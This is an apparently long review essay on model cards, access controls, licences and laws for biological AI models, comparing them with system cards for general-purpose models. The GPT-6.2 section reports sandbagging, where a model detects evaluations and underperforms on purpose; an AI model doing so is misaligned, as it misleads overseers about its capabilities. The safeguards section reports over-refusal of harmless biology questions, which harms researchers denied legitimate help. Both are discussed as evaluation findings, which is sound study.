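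The checks get stricter with each step. For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the developer might also hold a video call and look for publications or an ORCID. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. These checks can favour people at rich, established institutions, and one expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted applications reviewed by a person rather than automatically. The same checks would work for requests to see the middle layer of documentation.

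To place a model, a developer first needs to know whether it could help with any of the misuse scenarios that Carter and Butchello list for eight types of tool. They adapted the list from the Global Risk Index. Three further factors can raise the level, and a good model card already covers all three:

- **New experimental data.** Measurements that nobody else has, particularly on pathogens, may give the model abilities that other models lack. The training data section should describe them.
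- **Novel designs.** The concern is greater if the model produces working molecules very unlike natural ones, and greater still if laboratory tests have confirmed it. This belongs with the performance results.
- **Generality.** A model that works across many organisms may deserve a higher level than one limited to a single family. Results by species or protein family provide the evidence.

Training compute is not on the list, which seems right. Rivera points out that RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, while AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10²³, about 645 times as much. A rule based on compute would have flagged AlphaFold 3 and missed RFdiffusion.

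The hypothetical laboratory that predicts enzyme melting temperatures has one of the three risk factors, because it trained its model on 18,000 of its own measurements. Those measurements are of bacterial enzymes, so level 1 still looks right. But the list of scenarios includes making a pathogen's proteins more stable, so the laboratory should say in its risk statement that it has not tested the model on viral proteins.

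Evo 2 is harder to classify. It covers all domains of life, which suggests at least level 2, and scientists have since used it to design working phages, which could raise its level. Under the framework, only identifiable users should receive the full model, yet Arc Institute has published the weights for anyone to download. Carter and Butchello give no numerical cut-offs and describe their guidance as a starting point, so developers could reasonably disagree about the level.

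### The objection that managed access is premature

Writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) four months before the NTI framework appeared, Rivera concluded that managed access is not the most appropriate control for current biological design tools. Developers first need threat models, which describe who might cause harm, with which tool and how. Rivera argues that without threat models, nobody can say which tools need restrictions, who should manage them or who should get access.

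Restrictions also cause immediate problems. Most academic groups cannot afford to host a model for outside users or maintain the software, and they have no particular skill in judging strangers' intentions. Biologists who can only send queries usually cannot retrain the model on their own data or build it into other software. They may duplicate work, as when researchers built OpenFold to recreate AlphaFold 2 in open form.

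Carter and Butchello's misuse scenarios partly answer this objection, but they describe what a tool might do and leave out who would use it and what else that person would need. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that a proper assessment requires this knowledge and that many developers cannot get it. Rivera's argument is strongest at level 2, where many widely used research models might fall and the benefit of checking email addresses is uncertain. It is weaker at level 4, because a model that predicts which variants of a dangerous pathogen are worse would be worrying under almost any threat model, and fewer users would face the checks.

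The two papers agree more on what should happen next. Rivera expects that riskier tools could appear in the near to medium term and wants US national laboratories to expand the computing facilities that could host them. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting. Rivera also wants federal agencies to work with outside experts on threat models and lists of worrying capabilities. Developers can document their models before that work is finished, and their test results would help the agencies with it.

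### What licences and terms of use add

A developer who lets people download a model can still set conditions on its use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow only non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations such as universities, charities and government bodies, with an exception for journalism. A company may not use the weights even for non-commercial research. The terms also prohibit clinical use and any "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities". The source code is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, so a model card that listed only that licence would mislead companies about whether they can use the weights.

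The terms also cover derivatives, which include modified weights and any model trained on AlphaGenome's predictions to perform similarly, a method called distillation. For example, a university laboratory that distils AlphaGenome into a small model that runs on a laptop must include the original terms and a notice file when it shares the model, and mark any files it has modified. If it shares the model privately, it must make sure the recipient is a non-commercial organisation. It may also post the model publicly under the same terms, but it could not take the model into a start-up.

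Google can end a user's rights at any time, and the user must then delete every copy of the weights. This gives Google a legal claim that developers using permissive licences lack, but it has no technical way to erase the weights from someone else's computer.

Many developers instead combine a permissive licence with a separate acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the two conflict. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, and does not permit further limits on use. The definition of open source that governs such licences forbids discrimination against any field of activity. US courts are also often reluctant to enforce terms that a user could have reached only through a link. Only about a fifth of the popular open-weight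 models that Chae and colleagues surveyed had an acceptable use policy.

A developer who writes "not for designing toxins" on a card and attaches the MIT licence has warned users but probably hasn't imposed an enforceable ban. That may be enough for a harmless model, and Carter and Butchello suggest the MIT licence only for level 1. They want the licence to limit sharing to identifiable, legitimate users at level 2, and to prohibit further sharing at levels 3 and 4. They found no standard licences for this purpose. Biologists could adapt the revised Apache licence that Chae and colleagues outline for AI models in general. It includes an acceptable use policy and rules for outputs and distillation.

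Restrictive terms also have drawbacks for the developer. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative requires a permissive licence for the code of any model on its Virtual Cells Platform, so a developer who put a list of banned uses in the code's licence might not be able to submit the model.

Someone planning an attack would ignore these terms. They are more likely to influence universities and companies, which have lawyers who read the terms and something to lose by breaking them. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and suggest additional measures, such as making users acknowledge the safety information before downloading and having platforms remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

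## Keeping the card correct as the model is copied and changed

Once people can download a model, they can repackage it, train it further and publish the result under another name. The original card will usually be wrong about at least part of the new model. A card can also go out of date without any change to the model, for instance when the developers change the licence or hand the model to another organisation.

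Mitchell and colleagues recommended a new card for every release, but they were thinking of a developer who updates its own model. In biology, other people often make the changes. Epoch AI found that 253 (21%) of the 1,196 recent models in its catalogue were derivative models, made by training an existing model further. ESM-2 was the parent of 58 of them, ProtBERT of 15, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 of seven each. The true number of derivatives is probably higher, because Epoch AI searched for papers and would have missed copies uploaded without one.

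If Meta corrected an error in its ESM-2 documentation, 58 other teams would have to notice the correction and check their own documentation. Chae and colleagues use the term "documentation decay" for the wider problem of safety information becoming detached from a model as people modify and redistribute it.

### ESM3-open: a new owner and a new licence

The protein model ESM3-open came from EvolutionaryScale and is now available from Biohub. The two organizations' model cards describe it very differently.

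| | EvolutionaryScale's card | Biohub's card |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company's own, for non-commercial use | MIT |
| Use in drug development | Forbidden | No restriction |
| Training similar protein models on its outputs | Forbidden, even for non-commercial use | No restriction |
| Getting the weights | Log in, accept the licence and share information | No such step shown |
| Safety paragraph | Viral data and "some proteins" removed | The same, word for word |

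A biotechnology company would rule the model out if it relied on EvolutionaryScale's card, but could start work immediately if it read Biohub's. Neither card has a date or mentions the change, so someone who found both would have to work out which came later.

The safety paragraph is still accurate, because the new licence did not put viral proteins back into the training data. But access became easier, and a reviewer would want to know whether anyone reassessed the risk then. The paragraph still begins "Safety is an important part of our model", although "our" now refers to a different organisation. Biohub does not name EvolutionaryScale on the card, so a virologist wanting to ask which proteins the developers removed might not know whom to contact.

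A dated note about the transfer, the original developer's name, and a checksum for the weights would have fixed most of this. Without a checksum, readers cannot tell from the cards alone whether both organisations published identical files. Teams that build on a model should also record when they received it and under what licence. For example, a derivative of ESM3-open from the EvolutionaryScale period may still carry a non-commercial notice that its developers could now ask to remove.

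### Cards written by other people

Companies that package models for easier use often write their own cards, which tend to add practical instructions and leave out scientific warnings. Two examples are Helical's *Model Card for Evo 2* and OneScience's card for AlphaGenome, which OneScience adapted to run on DCUs, a type of processor made by the Chinese company Hygon.

| | Helical's card for Evo 2 | OneScience's card for AlphaGenome |
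|---|---|---|
| Added | Installation steps, hardware needs, training tokens for each model size | DCU support, scripts for scoring variants and for further training |
| Left out | Excluded viruses, data sources, risk assessment, test scores | Limitations, out-of-scope uses, test scores, terms for the weights |
| Likely to mislead | Protein sequences listed as an input; example code that fails | Apache 2.0 as the only licence; a suggested test on data the model has seen |

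Helical's additions are useful because a laboratory can learn before downloading anything that Evo 2 needs a recent NVIDIA graphics processor and that the largest model was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. But Helical lists protein sequences among the inputs, although Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on nucleotides. Both code examples also store the DNA in a variable called `sequences` and then try to process one called `data`, which does not exist. The user would notice this mistake because Python would stop with an error.

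She would get no such warning about viruses. Helical recommends Evo 2 for predicting the effects of mutations "across species" without mentioning that the model's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Arc's and NVIDIA's cards omit the exclusion too, so Helical isn't solely to blame. When the original developers put a warning only in a paper, everyone who later writes a card has to find it again.

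OneScience started from a much better card but left out Google DeepMind's warnings about distant DNA elements and personal genomes. Its card correctly gives Apache 2.0 as the licence for the source code, but does not mention Google DeepMind's non-commercial terms for the weights, which are also in the package.

OneScience's suggested test runs the "all_folds" version of AlphaGenome on a data folder called `train`. That version was trained on the whole reference genome, so the test would measure performance on DNA from the model's training data.

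OneScience also gives no results comparing its DCU version with the original. NVIDIA at least ran the BRCA1 test on both its conversion of Evo 2 and Arc's smallest model. Anyone who moves a model to new software or hardware should run a similar comparison and put both scores on the card.

### What a derivative's card should contain

Further training changes the model itself, so the new card needs more than corrected instructions. The *safety card* template that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models prioritizes what they call heritage. The developer records the parent model and its exact version, any further pretraining, any merging with other models and any design changes.

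A second group of fields covers models that influenced the new one without contributing weights, such as a model whose outputs were used as training data or one that scored the new model's answers. The developers of ESM3-open, a biological model, expanded 2.78 billion natural proteins to 3.15 billion sequences through "synthetic data augmentation", which implies about 370 million artificial sequences. Neither ESM3-open card names the model or method that produced them, so a reader cannot check whether that source had errors or data exclusions of its own.

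Chae and colleagues also want the parent's card to include a notice that its safety findings apply only to that release. Developers of derivatives may refer to the parent's card but should not copy it verbatim, and they should state which parts still apply. The template's checklist covers whether they compared the derivative's safety with the base model's and looked for deterioration.

Most of the remaining safety questions are about chatbots, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests or gives in to role-play. A protein model cannot refuse anything, so a biologist could keep the heritage fields and replace these questions with the misuse tests that suit biological models. Here is one way to divide the work:

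| Item | Carry over from the parent | Write or test again |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, exact version, checksum and link | New name, version and a list of changes |
| Licence | The parent's licence and the date of download | The new licence, if the parent's terms allow one |
| Training data | A link to the parent's data record | Sources, filters and counts for the new data |
| Data exclusion | The rule and the lists used | Whether the new data include anything from the excluded groups |
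| Input limits | Maximum length, accepted molecules | Whether the new software handles them the same way |
| Performance | The parent's scores, as a baseline only | Both models' scores on the same new test |
| Misuse | The parent's assessment, labelled as such | The assessment, if the new data or abilities could change it |

The data exclusion row matters most for safety. Anyone can train a copy of the model on the excluded data, as others did with the first Evo. A derivative's card can therefore be wrong if it copies "trained without viral data" from the parent's card, where the statement was true.

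Performance figures become inaccurate for a similar reason. If the parent model's developers held out a protein family for testing and another team then trains on that family, the old test no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar proteins. The new team also has to check its own test proteins against both the parent's training set and its own.

Suppose a plant-virus laboratory builds on an invented protein model whose developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes. Its card might include this:

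> We trained this model further from example-lab/protein-model, version 1.0, downloaded under the MIT licence on 4 May 2026. The parent's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. We added 6,200 coat proteins from plant viruses, so that exclusion does not apply to this model. On 12 plant-virus proteins kept out of our training data, the average rank correlation rose from 0.30 for the parent to 0.41. On the parent's 150 non-viral test proteins, it fell from 0.45 to 0.42. We repeated the parent's misuse test and the score did not change. We have not tested viruses that infect animals.

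The drop from 0.45 to 0.42 would matter to someone who planned to use the new model on all kinds of proteins. Training on a narrow set of proteins often makes a model slightly worse at others, and users can learn this only if the developers rerun the old test.

The laboratory must also decide whether to copy facts from the parent's card or link to them. Copied text goes out of date when the parent's developers correct their card, but links break when a model changes hands. It seems best to copy and date the few facts users need to avoid misusing the model by accident, such as exclusions and input limits, and to link to everything else.

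Doing all this is a lot of work for a doctoral student who has retrained ESM-2 for one experiment. Chae and colleagues set a lower minimum, which is a spot check of the main safety scenarios. In the longer run, they want hosting platforms to pass heritage information automatically from a parent model to its derivatives. Hugging Face's `base_model` field already does a small part of this by linking a derivative to its parent. They also want developers to sign cards cryptographically so that readers can detect changes.

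### A card that software can test

Microscopy developers have gone further than most biologists in making documentation checkable. The BioImage Model Zoo is a public collection of models that analyse microscope images, for example by outlining cells. Its format, which *Specifications for bioimage.io* describes, puts the documentation in a structured file called `rdf.yaml` that image-analysis programs such as ilastik can read. Part of the file for an invented model might look like this, without the description of the image axes:

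```
type: model
format_version: 0.5.9
name: Yeast nucleus finder
version: 1.1.0
version_comment: Retrained with 40 images from a second microscope
parent:
  id: example-nucleus-finder
inputs:
- id: image
  test_tensor:
    source: test_input.npy
outputs:
- id: mask
  test_tensor:
    source: test_output.npy
weights:
  onnx:
    source: weights.onnx
    opset_version: 17
```

The developer then works through these steps:

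1. She fills in the six required fields: the name, the type of resource, the version of the format, the inputs, the outputs and the weights.
2. She describes each input and output, including the order of its axes and any processing, such as rescaling the brightness. Another program can then prepare an image in exactly the same way.
3. She saves a test image and the output that the model produced from it. Anyone who runs the model on that image should get the same output, within a tolerance that she can set.
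4. She runs the checks with the command `bioimageio test`, as *Specifications for bioimage.io* recommends. INRAE's *Contribute to the BioImage.IO models*, a tutorial from the French agricultural research institute, separates a static check of the file's format from a dynamic check that runs the model.
5. She uploads the model to the zoo's website, which tests it again. A reviewer can edit and approve the entry, according to AI4Life's *Release of the new BioImage Model Zoo website*. AI4Life is a European project that develops the zoo.
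6. Each version gets its own permanent identifier, such as a DOI, so a paper can cite the exact version its authors used. AI4Life requires reproducibility tests for every model in the zoo.

A published *Core Compatibility Report* for a model nicknamed "zealous-snail" shows why the format check is not enough. The file was valid, but when the software ran the model, 7,494 of 3,932,160 output values (0.19%) differed from the expected ones by more than the tolerance. The largest relative difference was about 2%, between 0.288 and 0.294. That difference would have no effect if a biologist counts every value above 0.5 as part of a cell, but the same relative difference close to 0.5 could move the cell's edge.

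Small differences like these can come from changing the software or processor, as happens when someone repackages a model. With a test input and its expected output, OneScience's users could check the DCU version of AlphaGenome in minutes. A protein model's developer could provide a similar test with three sequences and their scores, including one sequence longer than the model's limit to reveal silent truncation.

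However, a model that outlines the wrong cells will still pass if its output stays the same. The zoo's format has good, separate fields for accuracy. A developer who reports an evaluation must give the number of samples, the results for each condition or cell type, and the role of the dataset, including whether it was used during training. But reporting an evaluation is optional, as is giving the licence, the training data and the parent model. The licence field accepts only standard licences, so it can't record custom terms like AlphaGenome's.

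If the developer leaves out the bias field, the software fills it with a general statement that microscopy models may depend on the imaging protocol, cell type or species. The statement is reasonable, but a reader could easily mistake it for something the developer had found. Leaving the field visibly empty would show that the developer hadn't filled it in.

Even a partly completed entry is better than relying on people to answer emails. *Assessing the reproducibility of a bioimage analysis workflow* describes an attempt to repeat a published study of how tissue moves in fruit flies. The researchers needed the original team's help, but several co-authors did not reply to their emails and nobody answered a question in the code repository. They concluded that depositing the trained model in the zoo or on Hugging Face would have made the work much easier to reproduce.

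Other fields may get a similar service. The European Bioinformatics Institute has started a pilot collection, BioAIrepo, that links each model's description to its training and test data. By September 2025 it held a few models for microscopy, splicing, protein structure and other tasks, according to *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*.

### Cards drafted by language models

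Writing a new card for every copy and version takes time, but language models can now do much of the drafting. Two studies from 2026 tested how well this works for machine-learning models in general.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) built one tool to reorganise existing cards and another to write cards from a model's files and papers. They tested both on 48 popular models on Hugging Face. The reorganising tool, which used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, put almost everything in the right section but lost a median of 4.5% of the facts, or about three of the 69 in a typical card. Even one lost fact would matter if it described which viruses were excluded.

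Of the 48 cards the writing tool produced, 26 were completely correct. The other 22 had errors in a median of one section. Typical mistakes were citations that did not support the statement next to them, and guesses presented as facts. The drafts matched the originals least well in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. The associated paper affected quality most, while configuration files made little difference. NVIDIA had similar results with its own drafting tool, which did far worse when given only code.

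These results come from favourable cases. Toma and colleagues chose models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, and they excluded derivative models because their cards often repeat the parent's text. The study therefore does not show whether a language model can identify which of the parent's statements are no longer true of a derivative.

The second study, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It matched 2,541 papers with their code repositories and Hugging Face pages, and language models used all three sources to write a reference card for each model or dataset. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 cards, giving the unedited drafts an average of about 3.3 out of 5 and the versions edited by another language model 4.1. The language models being tested then had to write each card from the paper alone.

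Zhang and colleagues measured completeness as the share of the fields filled in on the reference card that the draft also filled in:

completeness = (fields filled in on both cards) / (fields filled in on the reference card)

A draft that fills in 18 of 20 such fields scores 0.9, even if half the entries are invented, so accuracy has to be measured separately. The study found that models that filled in more fields tended to follow the source less closely. A developer who asks for a complete card may therefore get more entries that the source doesn't support.

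Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a card is correct. When three language models drafted the same cards, their entries on ethical considerations were among the most similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources, which led the models to write similar general text.

Today's models are considerably better than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But no language model can report that viruses were excluded or that a test failed if the developers never wrote it down. Language models could be more useful for checking cards. To measure what their reorganising tool had lost, Toma and colleagues used a language model to break each original card into single facts, then corrected the lists by hand. A team that builds on ESM-2 could break down ESM-2's documentation in the same way and mark each fact as still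 true, changed or untested for the new model.

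## What general-purpose developers report and what the law requires

The language models that can draft or check a biologist's model card have documentation of their own, and the largest developers' system cards contain far more evidence on biological misuse than the cards for ESMC, Evo 2 or AlphaGenome. Lawmakers have begun to require such documents, but the requirements exclude nearly every biological model.

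### Biology in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has separate sections for threat modelling, capability evaluations and safeguards, which developers of biological models often combine in one paragraph. It also groups the biological evaluations by purpose. Some help determine whether a model has reached OpenAI's "High" level of capability, others whether it has reached "Critical", and the rest are for information.

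Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one or carry out the whole process without a person. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. By his reading, scores fell slightly from the previous model on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests.

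Biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of the GPT-6.2 system card. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out three evaluations that Turner had not seen before. OpenAI describes all three as exploratory.

The first, Bio-Probe, tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared the results. In each trial, the model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Unpublished results are very unlikely to be in the training data, so OpenAI avoids the leakage that inflates many scores for protein models. The sample is small, so scores are imprecise. A model that predicted 15 of the 21 correctly would score 71%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 52% to 91%.

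EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and program new methods for prediction tasks, including enzyme function, protein stability, gene regulation and which phages infect which bacteria. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. It runs the test out of concern that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that evaluators would struggle to anticipate. Biologists build specialised models for these same tasks, so a high score would mean that a general-purpose model can make such tools itself.

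The third evaluation came from an outside group, Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, without further guidance once a run started. Sequitur assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could do with a few second-hand machines. OpenAI also says it has no "indicative threshold" for a worrying result, so no score on this test could have triggered a decision.

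OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might. They judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI published this judgment but withheld the findings because the details could point people towards harmful ideas.

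A general-purpose model may recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging when he reads the biology scores. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not confident that they don't. The problem hardly arises with a protein language model, which just returns probabilities when given a sequence. Its developer can take a low score more or less at face value if the test was good.

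### Outside testing before release

OpenAI relied on both its own staff and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, which tested Astra independently. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the non-profit received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

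Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded the questions Astra refused to answer, so the score measures the accuracy of its answers, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

ReproBAIT tests whether an AI agent can rebuild a published biological model from the scientific papers alone. A version of Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published baselines in some cases. This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's warning that agents might imitate a restricted tool by working from its papers. Withholding a model's weights may therefore not stop others from reproducing it if the developer has published a detailed method.

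The testing also led OpenAI to change the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio an early version with the external filters switched off, and it rarely refused one set of hazardous requests, although earlier models had always refused them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. Versions with the full production safeguards had always refused these requests, but the weakness still mattered because an attacker might get around the filters, or a developer might switch them off for trusted customers.

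### Two kinds of card, two kinds of gap

The card for a protein model contains much less information about misuse than these documents do, and much more about data.

| | General-purpose models | Biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | GPT-6 Astra: "diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information | Evo 2: sources, thresholds and genome counts, with some errors |
| Performance in biology | GPT-Rosalind-6: sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research | AlphaGenome: 37 results, each against a named competitor |
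| Misuse tests | GPT-6.2: named tests, grouped by the threshold they inform | ESMC: tasks not named; results left to a paper's appendix |
| Outside testers | GPT-6.2: SecureBio, Sequitur Research, two pandemic experts | ESMC: none named on the card |
| Corrections | GPT-6 Astra: dated change log | ESM3-open: two undated cards that contradict each other |

The first row shows that the biologists report training data better. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence and then explains how the model learns to reason. A virologist cannot tell from it which sequence databases the model was trained on, or whether OpenAI removed anything about pathogens. NVIDIA's entry on the Evo 2 genomes has flaws, but a reader could find them only because NVIDIA gave figures to check.

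Part of the difference on misuse is reasonable. A chatbot answers questions in plain English from millions of people, and its developer can pay for weeks of testing. A laboratory that predicts the melting temperatures of enzymes has neither the users nor the budget. But some of OpenAI's habits take very little effort. In the three and a half weeks after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI logged six changes with their dates. One corrected the scores on a set of health evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. If Biohub had kept such a log for ESM3-open, a biotechnology company could have seen when the licence changed.

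OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) comes closest to bridging the gap. It has separate sections on "beneficial capability evaluations", misuse-related evaluations and trust-based access. The misuse-related evaluations include predicting the function of variants of a human protein, SHP2, and predicting whether AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will still package DNA when its shell is altered. Protein language models can attempt tasks of this type too. If developers of both kinds of model ran the same version of a task, readers could compare a chatbot with a specialised tool on one scale.

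### Results that readers cannot compare

More evidence helps little if every company measures something different. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats vary so much that readers struggle to compare biological risk evaluations across providers.

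The uplift a company reports depends heavily on the baseline it chooses. In an invented example, one company reports that novices complete 40% of a laboratory planning task with its model and 25% with a search engine, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If it had instead used last year's model as the baseline, with which novices completed 38%, it would have reported an uplift of two points. A second company reports that its model scored 61% on a written test where experts average 22%. Readers can't tell from these figures which company's model adds more risk.

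Comparisons between one company's own model cards can also be unreliable. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that content-safety test scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

GovAI describes two further gaps. Developers have mostly evaluated the public versions of their models and have paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which approved users may face fewer restrictions. Regulators also have little information about how companies monitor and act on new findings about biological risk. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Developers of biological models could adopt both now, before each laboratory settles into its own format.

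### Safeguards that change after the card

A model card describes safeguards at or just before launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how they performed afterwards. BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts, written by specialists with doctorates and sorted by them into three tiers: topics that nobody should get help with from a public chatbot, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to pursue, and ordinary or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. A model's "refuse" score is the share of first- and second-tier prompts it declines, and its "permit" score is the share of third-tier prompts it answers. A model that refused everything would therefore have a refuse score of 100% and a permit score of 0%.

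SecureBio found movement in both directions:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 46% to 74% between runs. At first the model itself had declined the requests, but in the later run nearly all the refusals were blocks by a separate filter.
- Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in the month from early October 2026, while it answered slightly more of the ordinary questions.
- Claude Opus 5.5's permit score jumped from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, and its refuse score stayed near 99%.

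Chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, so a shift of a point or two could be chance. These shifts are much larger, and SecureBio traced the recent changes in Grok and Claude to the number of requests that the companies' filters blocked. The change in Claude was an improvement for biologists. In late October, Claude refused almost two-thirds of the harmless and borderline questions, and a week later it refused fewer than half. Anthropic wrote about reducing such false alarms in a card published on 9 November, but that card covers a different pair of models.

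Anyone who hosts a biological model can change its safeguards without changing the model, which can make the model card out of date. Biohub, for example, could alter the sequence filter on its platform in an afternoon. A card should therefore date its description of a safeguard and, if possible, link to a page that describes the current settings in general terms. Developers who publish open weights have less to update, because the effects of data exclusions are fixed in the weights until someone trains the model further.

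### What the laws require

Until recently, companies published system cards voluntarily. The European Union and three American states now require the developers of the largest models to document them.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must document | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models. Extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Technical file, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content. With systemic risk, also evaluations, risk mitigation and serious incidents | 2 August 2025; the European Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026 |
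| California's SB 53 | Developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A transparency report for each new model. Large developers also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
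| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus an annual independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The EU rules have two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must meet basic documentation requirements, but those who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not produce the technical file or the information for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, including biological risk.

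The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in details that the Act leaves out. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework for managing severe risks, then a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. The risks they must always consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Signing is voluntary, but GovAI notes that the Commission also uses the Code in judging companies that choose another way to comply. In GovAI's view, providers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. The model report goes to the regulator, so outside biologists may see only a summary.

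California's law requires developers to tell the public more. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a short transparency report, including the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. These items are close to the first two sections of the 2018 model card. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law builds on existing practice by letting developers publish this information in a system card or model card. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

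The news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework, which someone reading a model card cannot do.

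### Why most biological models fall outside

The largest version of ESM3 took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Dividing each legal threshold by that figure gives:

10²⁵ / (1.07 × 10²⁴) ≈ 9.3

10²⁶ / (1.07 × 10²⁴) ≈ 93

Training ESM3 took roughly 1/9 of the computing that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk and 1/93 of California's threshold. The open version that biologists can download is much smaller. The figures for other well-known models are below. The figure for Evo 2 is estimated from its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, using the same rule of thumb as for ESMC.

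| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold is larger by | California threshold is larger by | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | 47,000 times | 470,000 times | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10²³ | 72 times | 720 times | Yes |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2.37 × 10²³ | 42 times | 420 times | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 times | 93 times | Yes |
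| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 times | 45 times | Yes |

If the compute used to train the largest DNA model doubled every year, a successor to Evo 2 would pass the EU threshold in a little over two years and California's in five and a half. Passing either threshold would probably not be enough to bring the model under the law. The EU duties apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 far exceeds that compute figure, but it generates DNA sequences. California's SB 53 likewise covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general output.

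One provision of the EU AI Act could cover some biological models. The Commission may designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the criteria in Annex XIII give "biological sequences" as an example of an input and output type it can consider. But the provision applies only to general-purpose models. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which describes most academic protein models.

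Other parts of the Act can apply to a biological model if a company builds it into a product such as diagnostic software. Those duties concern the finished system, and the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

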